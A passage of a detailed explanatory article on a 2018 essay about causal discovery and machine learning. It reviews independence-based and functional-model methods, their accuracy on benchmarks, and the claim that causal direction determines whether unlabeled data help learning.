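# "Learning causality and causality-related learning": the 2018 essay by Zhang, Schölkopf, Spirtes and Glymour

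## The essay, its main claim and the concepts it uses

*Learning causality and causality-related learning* is a four-page essay by Kun Zhang, Bernhard Schölkopf, Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour about what causal discovery and machine learning can offer each other. Causal discovery means working out from data which variables cause which, mostly without experiments, while machine learning fits a model to examples so that it can predict new cases. The essay appeared online on 17 November 2017 and in print in January 2018 (volume 5, pages 26 to 29), in a special topic on machine learning in the journal National Science Review. Zhang, Spirtes and Glymour worked in the philosophy department of Carnegie Mellon University, and Schölkopf worked at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Germany.

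The journal files the essay under "perspectives". It summarizes results and contains no new theorem or experiment. Most of its claims get a sentence and a citation, and the arguments for them are in the cited papers. Zhang co-wrote nine of the sixteen cited works, and the first on the list is *Causation, Prediction, and Search*, a textbook by Spirtes, Glymour and Richard Scheines. This much self-citation is probably normal for a perspective, but it makes the essay closer to a research group's account of its own programme than to an outsider's survey.

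### The argument

The essay starts from the fact that large data sets usually cover a long period or are pooled from several places and experimental conditions. Standard machine learning assumes that every example comes from one fixed probability distribution, meaning that values and combinations of values keep occurring with the same frequencies. Pooled data often violate that assumption. Zhang and colleagues propose using causal models to understand and handle the violation, because a causal model divides a distribution into parts that can change separately. One can then ask which parts changed and which did not.

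The traditional way to obtain a causal model is to run experiments, but these are often too expensive, too slow or impossible. The longest part of the essay is therefore about extracting causal information from observational data, which are collected without intervention. The authors write that correlation does not *directly* imply causation, but that under various sets of assumptions one can recover the causal structure behind the data, at least to some extent. Methods with different assumptions recover different amounts of causal information. The authors also name six fields, from genomics to space physics, where researchers have applied such methods and often checked the predictions by experiment, but they cite no sources for this.

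The remaining part of the essay is about using causal knowledge in machine learning. Zhang and colleagues argue that knowing or assuming which variable is the cause helps with semi-supervised learning and domain adaptation. Semi-supervised learning trains a predictor on a few labeled examples and many unlabeled ones, and domain adaptation adjusts a predictor to a new setting.

The essay's thesis is that learning techniques help to find causes and that causal knowledge helps learning. Its only support for the first claim is one general sentence near the end. Mingming Gong, a frequent co-author of Zhang's, later gave more detail in *Bridging Causality and Learning* (2020). Gong pointed out that searching for the causal graph that best explains a data set is a model selection problem, so advances in model fitting carry over to it. Gong's examples are kernel methods and reinforcement learning.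 For the second claim, the essay relies mainly on three papers, two of which Zhang co-wrote.

The essay closes with two open problems. One is to develop "computationally efficient causal discovery methods that apply to more general situations". These situations presumably include hidden common causes and feedback, since the authors have just reported that some of the most informative methods mainly cover cases without them. The other problem is to work out which information about the underlying causal process is useful in various machine learning settings, and to find the optimal ways of using it. The authors think causal knowledge can improve a predictor, and they have examples, but in 2017 they had no general account of which knowledge does so or when.

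### Observing, intervening and confounding

An intervention changes one variable from outside and affects other variables only through that change. In the lecture *Introduction*, Zhang (2023) gave the example of smoking, which yellows the fingers and causes coughing. Seeing someone's yellow fingers is some reason to expect a cough, but intervening by painting their fingers yellow would not make them cough.

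P(Y | X = x) is the distribution of Y among the cases where X happens to equal x. P(Y | do(X = x)) is the distribution of Y when somebody sets X to x. X and Y are associated if P(Y | X = x) differs between at least two values of x, and X is a cause of Y if P(Y | do(X = x)) does. Yellow fingers are associated with coughing but don't cause it.

Smoking produces the association in this example. If the data did not include smoking, it would be a confounder, an unobserved common cause of two measured variables. Two formulas in Zhang's lecture make clear how a common cause misleads. Let T be a treatment, R recovery, and S a third factor that affects both, for instance how ill the patient was to begin with. The recovery rate among people who happened to get the treatment is

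P(R | T) = Σ P(R | T, S) P(S | T), summed over the values of S.

This is an average over degrees of illness, weighted by how ill the treated patients were. The rate that would follow from giving everyone the treatment is

P(R | do(T)) = Σ P(R | T, S) P(S).

The recovery rates inside the sum are the same, but the weights now reflect how ill patients are overall. If doctors keep the treatment for the worst cases, the first formula makes it look less effective than it is. In a randomized experiment, a coin toss decides who gets T, so the treated patients are on average as ill as everyone else, P(S | T) equals P(S), and the two formulas agree. Without an experiment, one needs data on S to compute the second formula, because data on T and R alone are not enough to determine the effect.

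A causal graph, or directed acyclic graph (DAG), represents such relations as arrows from direct causes to their effects, and the arrows never form a loop. One of Zhang's graphs runs from rain to wet ground to slippery ground. Knowing that it rained helps predict how slippery the ground is, but not once we know whether the ground is wet. Rain and slipperiness are therefore conditionally independent given wetness. More generally, the causal Markov condition says that, given its direct causes, a variable is independent of everything except its own downstream effects. This condition links the arrows, which aren't visible in a table of data, to patterns of independence that can be tested for in the table.

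The link is loose. In *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021), Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues note that a chain of three variables and the same chain with both arrows reversed imply the same conditional independence, so conditional independence tests cannot tell them apart. With only two variables, there is no conditional independence to test. Their example is the correlation in Europe between the frequency of storks and the human birth rate. Storks might bring babies, babies might attract storks, or economic development might drive both. Without further assumptions, observational data on the two variables fit each explanation equally well.

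### The cause and the mechanism

The assumption that carries most weight in the second half of the essay concerns one cause and one effect with no confounder between them. Probability theory always allows one to write their joint distribution as

P(cause, effect) = P(cause) P(effect | cause).

The first factor, P(cause), is how often each value of the cause occurs. The second, P(effect | cause), is the mechanism, which gives the effects that follow from each value. P(effect) P(cause | effect) is mathematically just as correct, but Zhang and colleagues prefer the version that starts from the cause because they think its two factors reflect real processes in the world and change independently of each other.

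For example, *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) describes an outbreak in which many more people fall ill while the symptoms that the disease produces stay the same. P(disease) changes, but P(symptom | disease) does not. A doctor reasons from symptom to disease. During the outbreak, more people have the symptom, and a person who has it is more likely to have the disease, so P(symptom) and P(disease | symptom) both change. The outbreak therefore changes one factor in the causal direction and two in the reverse direction.

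A new strain that rarely causes fever would do the reverse, changing the mechanism but perhaps not the number of patients. Both events are distribution shifts, differences between the data used to train a model and the data it is later applied to, but they call for different responses. According to *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026), a symptom becomes useless for detecting a disease if the shift affects how the disease produces it. (This seems slightly too strong, since the link could be relearned from new labeled cases.) If only the prevalence changes, the old model still predicts the symptoms, with some loss of statistical efficiency.

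Zhang's 2023 lecture includes a small example with real data, comparing population growth with growth in total food consumption in 174 countries and areas over two successive periods between 1990 and 2002. A straight line that predicts food consumption from population growth, presumably the causal direction, has a slope of 0.92 in one period and 1 in the other. A line that predicts population growth from food consumption has slopes of 0.64 and 0.44. Zhang labels the comparison "Invariance!", which slightly overstates the result, because the intercepts of the two lines in the causal direction differ by 0.94. Still, the slope in the causal direction barely changed, while both the slope and the intercept changed in the backward direction, roughly as one would expect under the assumption. This is one data set, picked for teaching, and the slides give no margins of error.

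The word "independent" has two meanings here, which Schölkopf and colleagues distinguish in their 2021 paper. The first is that changing one mechanism does not change the others, and the second is that knowing one mechanism gives no information about the others. Under either meaning, the variables themselves can still be dependent, as disease and symptom are. The essay's phrase "change independently" has the first meaning, which is the one domain adaptation requires. The essay's argument about unlabeled data requires the second.

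Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues had already presented both ideas in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (2012), which Zhang co-wrote and the essay cites. They defend the assumption as plausible. For instance, the basic machinery that splices genetic transcripts may be stable across species even though their genomes differ, so a model of the machinery in one species should also work for another. They also explain why the assumption usually fails in the direction from effect to cause: P(effect) and P(cause | effect) each depend on both the original cause and the original mechanism, so the two are related.

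None of this is a proof. *Causal versions of Maximum Entropy and Principle of Insufficient Reason* (2021) first describes the independence of mechanisms as an informal principle, then gives one formal version from the literature. In that version, the shortest description of the joint distribution consists of separate descriptions of P(cause) and P(effect | cause), so compressing them together saves no space. This makes the idea about information precise, but it is still hard to check because no algorithm can compute the length of the shortest description in general.

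The assumption can also fail. According to the 2012 paper, the machine learning researcher Amos Storkey described several cases in which both factors change at once. In one, the data sets correspond to different values of a common cause of the two variables, which the essay's proviso about confounders rules out. In another, a common effect of the two variables determines who gets into the sample. If an overfull hospital starts to admit only patients with severe symptoms, the share of people with the disease changes in its records, and so does the frequency of symptoms among them, although the biology is the same. Zhang and colleagues discuss biased samples only as an obstacle to causal discovery, not when they recommend the assumption for learning.

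### How Zhang restated the idea later

Zhang kept the two-way framing in *Learning Causality and Learning with Causality: A Road to Intelligence*, a talk at Peking University (Zhang, 2019). The talk covered how to learn causal relations from observational data and why the causal view helps when data are heterogeneous. In the abstract, Zhang also asks how people might achieve general-purpose AI, a question that does not appear in the 2017 essay.

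The essay is mostly about how given variables are connected, and the larger change since then is the search for the variables themselves. By the time of a Caltech colloquium, *Learning Causality and Using Causality for Learning*, Zhang (2021) was also asking whether one can locate hidden causal variables by analyzing only the measured ones. This became the central question in a July 2026 talk at Shenzhen University, *Causal representation learning and causal generative AI* (Zhang, 2026). On this view, image pixels and questionnaire answers often reflect hidden causes and do not themselves cause anything of interest. The later work still assumes that causal systems are modular. In the abstract of another talk, *Causal Representation Learning*, Zhang derives "minimal changes and independent changes" from modularity, and the 2026 abstract relies on modularity to recover the hidden variables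 from observational data. In 2017, independent change served mainly to describe how known variables behave.

Zhang, Spirtes and Glymour still work together at Carnegie Mellon, where they lead the CMU CLeaR-Aether Group with Joseph Ramsey. According to its website, the group studies causal discovery, causal representation learning and causality-related machine learning. The last of these now includes generative AI and world models as well as transfer learning. The company Aether AI funds part of the work. In June 2026 the group released its causal discovery software, causal-learn, as an online platform that runs with AI agents. *Peacocks Eating Ice Cream*, a Carnegie Mellon news story from autumn 2025, describes two of the group's projects, one to get image generators to combine concepts that never occurred together in their training data and one to find regulatory relations among genes without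 laboratory experiments. Zhang told the university that he dreams of an automated platform that takes in all the observed data and proposes which entities should exist, how to measure them and how to manipulate them.

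## Finding causal relations in data without experiments

The essay describes two families of methods for causal discovery. The older one uses only information about which variables are independent of each other. It works on many kinds of data but often can't determine the direction of a causal arrow. The newer one also makes assumptions about the form of the causal relation, and can then determine the direction. The essay covers each family in about a paragraph. *Causal discovery and inference* (Spirtes and Zhang, 2016) and *Review of Causal Discovery Methods Based on Graphical Models* (Glymour, Zhang and Spirtes, 2019) are longer reviews that give the details.

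### Searching by independence

The PC algorithm is named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour. It begins by joining every pair of variables with a plain line. It then removes the line between any two variables that are independent, either on their own or given some of the other variables. Finally, it adds arrowheads wherever the pattern of removals allows only one direction.

In the structure X → Z ← Y, Z is a common effect of X and Y. *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data* (Mooij, Peters and colleagues, 2014) gives an example in which X is an empty battery, Y is a broken starter and Z is a car that won't start. Batteries and starters fail separately, so X and Y are independent, and PC removes the line between them without conditioning on Z. Among cars that won't start, however, X and Y are dependent, because if the battery is fine then the starter is probably broken.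 Conditioning on Z creates this dependence only if both arrows point into Z, so PC can draw X → Z ← Y.

Now suppose the truth is X → Z → Y, as with rain, wet ground and slippery ground. PC then removes the line between X and Y only after conditioning on Z. The same happens if the truth is X ← Z ← Y or X ← Z → Y. PC leaves X — Z — Y without arrowheads, and a better independence test would not help. By Bayes' rule,

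P(X) P(Z | X) P(Y | Z) = P(Y) P(Z | Y) P(X | Z) = P(Z) P(X | Z) P(Y | Z).

The chain, the reversed chain and the common cause build the joint distribution in different ways, but all three can produce the same distributions unless the form of the mechanisms is restricted. The three graphs form an equivalence class, which the PC algorithm outputs.

More variables can help. Suppose X → Z ← Y and Z also causes W. PC finds the two arrows into Z as before. If W caused Z, X and W would be independent without conditioning on Z. They aren't, so Z must cause W, and PC recovers the whole graph.

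Besides the causal Markov condition, PC needs the faithfulness assumption, which says that every conditional independence in the population follows from the graph. Suppose a drug lowers blood pressure directly and raises it by exactly the same amount through a side effect. The drug and blood pressure would then be independent, and PC would delete a real arrow. Spirtes and Zhang point out that exact cancellation has probability zero under any smooth prior over the strengths of the effects, but with limited data a near-cancellation leads to the same error. *Where Causal Discovery Breaks on Real Data* (Jonnalagedda, Baidya and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2013 result that a stronger version of faithfulness fails for a large share of possible parameter values, and recent work on how one wrong independence decision spreads through the rest of PC's output.

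Given these assumptions and no confounders, PC converges to the right equivalence class as the sample grows, but it gives no error probabilities for a finite sample. It is fast if each variable has few direct causes, and Glymour and colleagues consider it feasible for tens of thousands of variables. They report one of the experimental checks that the 2017 essay mentions without a source. Researchers ran PC on the activity of 21,326 genes in 47 samples of the plant *Arabidopsis thaliana* and ranked the genes by their estimated effect on flowering time. Five of the top 25 were already known to affect it. The researchers could test nine of the others with viable mutants, and four of these also affected flowering time. Glymour and colleagues give no success rate for randomly chosen genes, but four in nine is presumably well above that rate.

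Fast causal inference (FCI) drops the assumption that there are no confounders. Suppose X → Y and W → Z, and an unmeasured U causes both Y and Z. X and Z are independent, so FCI puts an arrowhead at Y on the line between Y and Z. Y and W are independent, so it puts another arrowhead at Z. An arrow with two heads means that neither variable causes the other, so Y and Z must have a hidden common cause. FCI cannot determine whether X causes Y, shares a hidden cause with it, or both, and neither can any other method that relies only on conditional independence.

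Greedy equivalence search (GES) compares graphs by a score, which typically rises with how well the graph fits the data and falls with each extra parameter. GES starts from a graph with no arrows and keeps adding the arrow that most improves the score, moving each time to the equivalence class of the new graph. When no addition improves the score, it removes arrows in the same way. With enough data, GES arrives at the same equivalence class as PC under nearly the same assumptions, but as of 2019 it had no version of its own for hidden confounders.

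### Telling cause from effect with two variables

If there are only two variables, PC can at most detect that they are connected. Functional causal models get further by restricting how an effect depends on its cause. The effect is written as Y = f(X, E), where X is the cause and E is noise, independent of X, that represents everything else affecting Y. The restriction is needed to tell cause from effect because, if f can be any function, either variable can always be written as a function of the other and independent noise.

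The essay names three models:

- the linear, non-Gaussian, acyclic model (LiNGAM), Y = aX + E
- the additive noise model, Y = f(X) + E
- the post-nonlinear model, Y = f2(f1(X) + E), where f2 is an invertible distortion, for instance by a measuring instrument

The post-nonlinear model includes the other two as special cases.

An example shows why the noise is independent of the input only in the true direction. Let Y = X + E, where X and E are independent and uniform between −1 and 1. The best line for predicting Y from X leaves the error E, which is independent of X. The best line for predicting X from Y has slope 1/2 and leaves the error X − Y/2 = (X − E)/2. This error is uncorrelated with Y but depends on it. If Y is 2, then X and E are both 1 and the error is 0. If Y is 0, then E = −X and the error can be anything from −1 to 1. The spread of the errors changes with Y, which shows that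 Y is not the cause.

The calculation fails if X and E are both Gaussian (normally distributed), because the backward error is then independent of Y too, so the two directions look alike. A theorem by Darmois and Skitovich implies that this is the only exception in the linear case. Spirtes and Zhang argue that exactly Gaussian variables are rare, because a sum of independent variables is Gaussian only if every one of them is. They concede that the direction gets harder to find as the data get closer to Gaussian, and they leave open whether real noise is usually non-Gaussian enough. If f is curved, the additive noise model can usually find the direction even with Gaussian noise, because the curve stretches the noise differently in different places.

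Researchers fit the model in both directions and test whether the estimated noise is independent of the supposed cause. If only one direction passes, they take it as the causal direction. If neither passes, the model is wrong or there is a confounder. If both pass, the model cannot distinguish cause from effect. With more than two variables, they can run PC first and use a functional model only for the lines that PC left without a direction.

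### The five exceptions

Zhang and Hyvärinen (2009), in *On the Identifiability of the Post-Nonlinear Causal Model*, worked out when both directions can pass even with unlimited data. Suppose Y = f2(f1(X) + E) is true and a backward model X = g2(g1(Y) + E′) fits as well. Let t be X with the distortion g2 undone, and let h be the function that turns t into f1(X). If the functions and densities are smooth and the noise can take any value, one of these five situations must hold:

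| | Noise E | Transformed cause t | Function h |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Gaussian | Gaussian | linear |
| II | log-mix-lin-exp | log-mix-lin-exp | linear |
| III | log-mix-lin-exp | one-sided asymptotically exponential, but not log-mix-lin-exp | strictly monotonic, with a slope that goes to 0 at one end |
| IV | log-mix-lin-exp | generalized mixture of two exponentials | as in III |
| V | generalized mixture of two exponentials | two-sided asymptotically exponential | as in III |

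A density p(v) is log-mix-lin-exp (log-mixed-linear-and-exponential) if log p(v) = c₁exp(c₂v) + c₃v + c₄, with c₁ negative and c₂c₃ positive. It is a generalized mixture of two exponentials if it is proportional to (c₁exp(c₂v) + c₃exp(c₄v)) raised to the power c₅. It is asymptotically exponential on one side if the slope of log p(v) approaches a non-zero constant at one end, and on two sides if it does so at both ends.

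Situation I is the familiar linear Gaussian case. The other four were new, and they are probably rare because they require the noise, the cause and the function to match closely. It follows from the table that the direction is identifiable if the noise belongs to none of the three families in the noise column, or if f1 is not invertible, for example because the effect first rises and then falls as the cause increases. These results all assume that the post-nonlinear model is true and that there is no confounder.

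### Four problems with the data

The essay lists five ways in which real data violate the assumptions above. Four are mainly obstacles, but a distribution that changes over time or between data sets can also help to find causes, as a later section explains.

If X causes Y and Y = f(X) exactly, there is no noise to test. Some methods instead assume that the distribution of X is unrelated to the shape of f. Where f is flat, many values of X give nearly the same value of Y, so the values of Y cluster there. The distribution of Y is therefore related to the shape of the inverse function, and this asymmetry indicates which variable is the cause. Mooij and colleagues found that these methods gave inconsistent results. Earlier work had reported accuracies of around 80% for two of the original versions, but they did only somewhat better than chance on a larger set of real examples. In one of the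 two standard setups, their accuracy fell to chance after the researchers added a little noise.

**Measurement error.** In the chain X → Z → Y, X and Y are independent given the true value of Z, but usually not given a noisy measurement of it. PC may then wrongly keep a line between X and Y. The essay cites conditions under which the data determine some or all of the error-free model, even if the size of the error is unknown. Zhang et al. hoped that practical methods would follow.

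**Selection bias.** If the data covered only cars that won't start, empty batteries and broken starters would be correlated, as in the example above. If selection depends only on the effect, functional models can still recover the causal direction under suitable conditions. The essay leaves open how to handle more general kinds of selection.

**Time series sampled too rarely.** Suppose two series follow x(t) = A x(t−1) + e(t), where e is noise and

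A = [[0.8, 0.5], [0, −0.8]].

The 0.5 means that the second series affects the first one step later. If one observes only every second step, the relation between successive observations is

A² = [[0.64, 0], [0, 0.64]],

and the effect has vanished. Over two steps, the second series reaches the first by two routes. It can act at once and persist (0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4), or first reverse its own sign and then act (−0.8 × 0.5 = −0.4), and the two cancel. If −0.8 were −0.7, an effect of 0.05 would remain, a tenth of the real one.

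The noise that accumulates between observations still contains a trace of the effect. Several matrices generally fit the data equally well if this noise is Gaussian. But if it is non-Gaussian, with a different distribution in each series, and some further technical conditions hold, the data determine A itself, including the 0.5. Gong, who helped prove this, recalls in *Bridging Causality and Learning* that many researchers had thought the problem hopeless.

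### How often the methods are right

In an early test, a 2008 competition, the post-nonlinear model found the right causal direction in all eight pairs of variables. Mooij and colleagues later collected 100 real pairs with a known direction, such as altitude and temperature, from 37 data sets. The original additive noise method, one of the best overall, was right for 63 ± 10% of them, where guessing would give 50%. Pairs from the same data set are related, so the 100 pairs were weighted to count as only 37. Mooij and colleagues estimated that they would need about 120 for an accuracy of 65% to be statistically significant, because they had compared 37 methods. They concluded that collecting more test data was more urgent than inventing more methods.

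The real pairs may also have quirks. One of the better methods for noiseless relations, which in effect only compared each variable's standard deviation with its range, did well on the real pairs but no better than chance on simulated ones.

Benchmark accuracy gives little indication of how far to trust a method's answer for one new data set. Prakash, Xia and Erosheva (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Bivariate Functional Causal Discovery*, reviewed the main papers, software and applications of functional models. They found that most do not formally control errors. Many programs choose the direction in which the noise looks less dependent on the input, however small the difference.

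Prakash and colleagues propose testing each direction separately, checking both that the model fits and that the noise is independent. The tests may reject only X → Y, only Y → X, both or neither. These outcomes are interpreted much as above, except that the tests may also reject neither because the sample is too small. Prakash and colleagues then repeat the procedure on resampled data to see how stable the outcome is. Zhang and Hyvärinen had already described the four outcomes informally in 2009, so only the formal testing framework and the resampling are new.

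Prakash and colleagues simulated 100 data sets of 3,000 points in which X caused Y through a moderately curved relation. DirectLiNGAM, a standard program that assumes a straight line, inferred the wrong direction every time, and resampling supported the wrong answer 100% of the time. The new procedure rejected both directions every time. But when the relation was linear and the noise only slightly non-Gaussian, DirectLiNGAM was right in 96% of cases, while the new procedure was right in 70% and inconclusive in the other 30%.

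They also tried both methods on three of the real pairs, chosen because the data looked roughly linear. DirectLiNGAM got all three wrong. The new procedure got one right and was inconclusive on the others. Three pairs are too few to measure accuracy, and the test they used has no general guarantee for post-nonlinear models.

### Progress on the first open problem

The essay asked for computationally efficient methods that apply to more general situations, and hidden variables are the most obvious gap. Spirtes and Zhang give a time-series example in which an unmeasured series drives two measured ones. The usual regression reports an effect of 0.35 from the second measured series on the first, where none exists, and estimates the real effect in the other direction as 0.08 instead of 0.1. Non-Gaussian noise again makes it possible to recover the true values, provided that there are no more hidden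 series than measured ones and some technical conditions hold.

Prakash and colleagues describe a more recent test by Schkoda and Drton (2025), which checks whether a linear non-Gaussian model fits the data, with or without a hidden confounder. For one of the three real pairs, daily temperature and ozone at a Swiss site, the two-test procedure had rejected both causal directions. Schkoda and Drton found that a linear model became tenable once they allowed for one confounder. Their test can suggest why another method failed, but it doesn't find the causal direction.

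Pretrained models are a larger change. *FoundCause* (2026) presents a model that learns from many simulated causal systems and then infers a graph for new data, allowing for hidden confounders. Its developers evaluated it on 14 real and semi-synthetic benchmarks with 8 to 46 variables and on the cause-effect pairs. This approach addresses both halves of the open problem, since a trained model can process a new data set without a new search. But its accuracy depends on how closely the training simulations resemble the data, whereas FCI is correct in large samples if its stated assumptions hold.

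That dependence also makes benchmark scores hard to interpret. According to *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026), three of the standard test networks are purely synthetic. In *CausalArena*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared classical, neural and pretrained methods on several kinds of simulated systems and on public real data. No method was best on every dataset, and methods that did well on standard synthetic systems did not reliably do well on the real data. They warn that a pretrained model may score well partly because its training data came from simulators similar to those that produced the test data.

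The most discouraging recent evidence comes from company data. Jonnalagedda and colleagues followed 2,901 US firms over 31 quarters and recorded 71 types of corporate action and 11 items from financial statements. Experts judged which actions directly affect each item, and the researchers tested how well various methods ranked those actions above the rest. Ranking actions by their simple correlation with later values of an item placed a direct action above an indirect or unrelated one 64% of the time. None of the causal discovery methods exceeded 58%, even though the researchers had used the experts' judgments to tune the methods' settings.

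The comparison isn't an entirely fair test of the methods. The "truth" is expert opinion, and all three annotators agreed on only 95 of the 222 direct pairs. The relatives of PC and FCI were too slow to run without restrictions, which shows that the efficiency problem remains. Much of the difficulty also comes from the data. More than half of the action types were too rare for a basic test to detect a small effect reliably, and a typical action coincided with another in the same firm and quarter 89% of the time. If two actions always occur together, no method can separate their effects from these data alone.

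## When unlabeled data can improve a predictor

Labels are often expensive, so a hospital may have thousands of scans but only a few dozen that a specialist has read. Semi-supervised learning also uses the unread scans. Schölkopf and colleagues argued in 2012 that whether this can work depends on the causal direction. They treated that direction as known, so their argument doesn't depend on the discovery methods described above. The essay uses their argument to support its claim that causal knowledge helps learning.

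### The argument

Let X be the features and Y the label. Causal learning predicts an effect from its causes, and anticausal learning predicts a cause from its effects. Both aim to estimate P(Y | X). Unlabeled examples are values of X without Y, so they directly improve only the estimate of P(X). They can improve the estimate of P(Y | X) only if P(X) carries information about it.

Suppose first that X causes Y and there is no confounder. P(X) is then the distribution of the cause, and P(Y | X) is the mechanism. If the two are independent, P(X) carries no information about P(Y | X), so more unlabeled data cannot improve the estimate of P(Y | X). *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) uses the example of weather stations, where altitude affects temperature. Learning the altitudes of a thousand more stations, without their temperatures, would not help estimate how much colder it gets higher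 up.

If Y causes X, the independent factors are P(Y) and P(X | Y). P(X) and P(Y | X) each depend on both factors, so knowing P(X) can narrow down what P(Y | X) might be.

Schölkopf and colleagues give the example of handwritten digits. A person's intention to write a 7 produces a hand movement and then an image, so the label causes the image. Different intentions produce different shapes, so the images tend to form clusters, which an algorithm can find without labels. A few labeled images may then be enough to tell which digit each cluster represents. The cluster assumption is that points in the same cluster share a label.

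This half of the argument shows only that unlabeled data *may* help. *Semi-supervised learning, causality, and the conditional cluster assumption* (von Kügelgen, Mey and colleagues, 2019) cites a 2008 result that relying on clusters can make predictions worse even if each of two classes has a simple bell-shaped distribution. If the classes overlap, the best boundary may not run through the region between them with the fewest data points.

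### A condition missing from the essay

According to the essay, if the features cause the label and there is no confounder, unlabeled data "are not helpful". The 2012 paper also requires the cause and mechanism to be independent, and presents the conclusion as a hypothesis. The essay mentions independence later, when discussing domain adaptation, but treats it as something that holds whenever there is no confounder.

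Unlabeled data can help predict an effect from its cause even when there is no confounder. Geiger and Kern (2025), in *On the Role of Priors in Bayesian Causal Learning*, describe a cause with mean μ and an effect that equals the cause plus a constant ψ. If we have reason to believe that ψ is close to μ, we can estimate μ from unlabeled values of the cause and so learn roughly what ψ is. Geiger and Kern point out that this information was already contained in the prior belief linking the two numbers. They prove that if the prior beliefs about cause and mechanism are independent, unlabeled causes don't change the estimate of the mechanism. Mey and Loog (2019), in *Semi-Supervised Learning and Improved Generalization*, credit Seeger (2000) with essentially the same result.

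Unlabeled data can slow learning when the learner wrongly assumes that the cause and the mechanism are related. Geiger and Kern simulated a cause and a mechanism with unrelated parameters, but gave the learner a prior in which those parameters were correlated. The more unlabeled causes the learner received, the more slowly it learned.

Wu, Gong and colleagues (2022), in *On causality in domain adaptation and semi-supervised learning*, worked out how fast a predictor improves in each direction. Their measure is the excess risk, which is how much worse the predictor does on average than the best possible one. With m labeled and n unlabeled examples from the same distribution, it shrinks roughly in proportion to

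- k/m if X causes Y, where k is the number of values X can take
- (k′ + 1)/(m + n) if Y causes X, where k′ is the number of possible labels.

With 100 labeled and 9,900 unlabeled examples, the first denominator is 100 and the second is 10,000. The first result follows almost directly from the assumption that P(X) and P(Y | X) have unrelated parameters. The second requires that unlabeled data alone determine how X is distributed for each label, which Wu and colleagues call a strong condition. Some mixtures of yes/no variables violate it. With Gaussian clusters, the unlabeled data determine the clusters, but matching labels to them requires other information. Both results apply to large samples and assume the general form of the distributions is known.

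In the linear Gaussian case, both causal directions fit equally well. The difference between causal and anticausal learning therefore depends on both the joint distribution and which two factors one assumes to be unrelated.

Some recent theory takes it as settled that unlabeled data cannot improve a predictor in a causal model. *When few labeled target data suffice* (2025) covers only anticausal models, on the grounds that unlabeled data in a causal model provide information only about P(X).

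### Choosing where to fit well

Even if cause and mechanism are independent, unlabeled data can reduce the average error in causal learning. The argument above is about estimating P(Y | X) at each value of X, but researchers usually judge a predictor by its average error, which also depends on how often each value of X occurs. Mey and Loog make this point, as do von Kügelgen and colleagues.

Unlabeled inputs matter most when the model is too simple to fit well everywhere. Suppose that Y = X² and we have to predict Y with a straight line. If the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the line with the smallest squared error is x − 1/6. If they are spread evenly between 1 and 2, it is 3x − 13/6. Ten labeled points give only a rough idea of where most inputs lie. Unlabeled inputs add no information about the curve, but they can show where the line most needs to be accurate.

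Geiger and Kern suggest that unlabeled data may also help when the inputs are complicated, such as text or audio. A system often first learns to summarize such inputs as a set of useful features and then predicts from those. Unlabeled inputs may improve the summary, even in causal learning, so the essay's "not helpful" is too strong as practical advice.

### The 2012 meta-analysis

Schölkopf and colleagues reanalyzed published results from three comparisons of learning with and without unlabeled data, after sorting the data sets by causal direction. They classified a data set as causal if some features caused the target and none was an effect of it or shared a hidden cause with it. They classified it as anticausal or confounded if at least one feature was an effect of the target or shared a hidden cause with it. They classified the rest as unclear.

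| Task | Data sets | Causal sets | Anticausal or confounded sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, benchmark collection | 8 | 1, no significant gain | gains in most |
| Classification, UCI repository | 26 | 3, no significant gain | gains in several |
| Regression | 31 | 9, usually little gain (p = 0.6523) | 7, gains in all (p = 0.0156) |

The benchmark comparison is the weakest of the three. Its semi-supervised methods were not extensions of the ordinary classifiers they were compared with, so a difference in performance could have come from the method rather than the unlabeled data. They also had access to the test inputs during training. The UCI comparison avoids both problems. It used self-training, in which a classifier learns from the labeled examples, labels some of the unlabeled ones and learns again, so one can compare each classifier with its own supervised version.

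The p-values come from a Wilcoxon signed-rank test of whether unlabeled data reduced the error. With seven data sets, the smallest p-value the two-sided test can give is 0.0156 (2/128), which occurs whenever all seven change in the same direction. It is evidence that the gains were consistent, but not that they were large. The p-value of 0.6523 for the causal sets does not show that unlabeled data had no effect on them, since a test on nine data sets could easily miss a modest gain. Neither test compares the two groups, although the hypothesis predicts a difference between them.

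The sorting is also open to question. Schölkopf and colleagues call it subjective, and they counted a data set as causal if they believed that the dependence was *mainly* due to X causing Y, though they did sort the regression data before analyzing it. In their conclusion they call the meta-analysis preliminary, which seems right. In a 2021 review, Schölkopf and colleagues omit that caveat and write that the study "empirically corroborated these predictions".

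### Language tasks

Jin, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) carried out a larger meta-analysis on language in *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters*. They classified tasks by how people produce the data. Someone writes a summary after reading an article, so summarizing is causal learning. A reviewer's opinion comes before the review, so inferring the opinion from the text is anticausal. Translation can be either, depending on which text is the original.

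Across 55 published causal results, the average gain from unlabeled data was 0.04 points, compared with 1.70 points across 50 anticausal results, a significant difference (p = 0.011). This is better evidence than the 2012 tests because it compares the groups directly. However, the standard deviation of the causal results was 4.23 points, about twice that of the anticausal ones. Unlabeled data apparently helped considerably in some causal tasks and hurt considerably in others, despite the near-zero average. The results also cover many different tasks and methods, and Jin and colleagues concede that there may be selection bias.

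They also ran an experiment in which they controlled the causal direction. They encrypted English sentences by replacing each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, then added noise to either the English or the cipher text, so the noisy text was the effect. They scored the predictions with BLEU, which measures overlap with the correct text on a scale from 0 to 100. Unlabeled data improved the prediction of the noisy text from the clean text by 1.84 and 4.05 points in the two versions of the experiment, and the prediction of the clean text from the noisy text by 38 points in both.

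The result is in the predicted direction, but the gap is probably exaggerated. The semi-supervised method trained the model to repair corrupted text, which is also a large part of the anticausal task.

Jin and colleagues then tested the formal version of the premise, which is based on shortest descriptions. As a stand-in for these, they measured how well language and translation models compressed six sets of translated text. If the premise holds, compressing the original first and then the translation should take less space than the reverse order, and it did in five of the six sets. For English texts translated into Spanish, for example, it took 2,080 kilobits, compared with 2,427 in the reverse order.

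The exception was French translated into English. For this pair, starting with English was shorter whichever text was the original, so the choice of language seems to have mattered more than the causal direction. Jin and colleagues could not test whether any of the differences were statistically significant.

### Features that are causes and features that are effects

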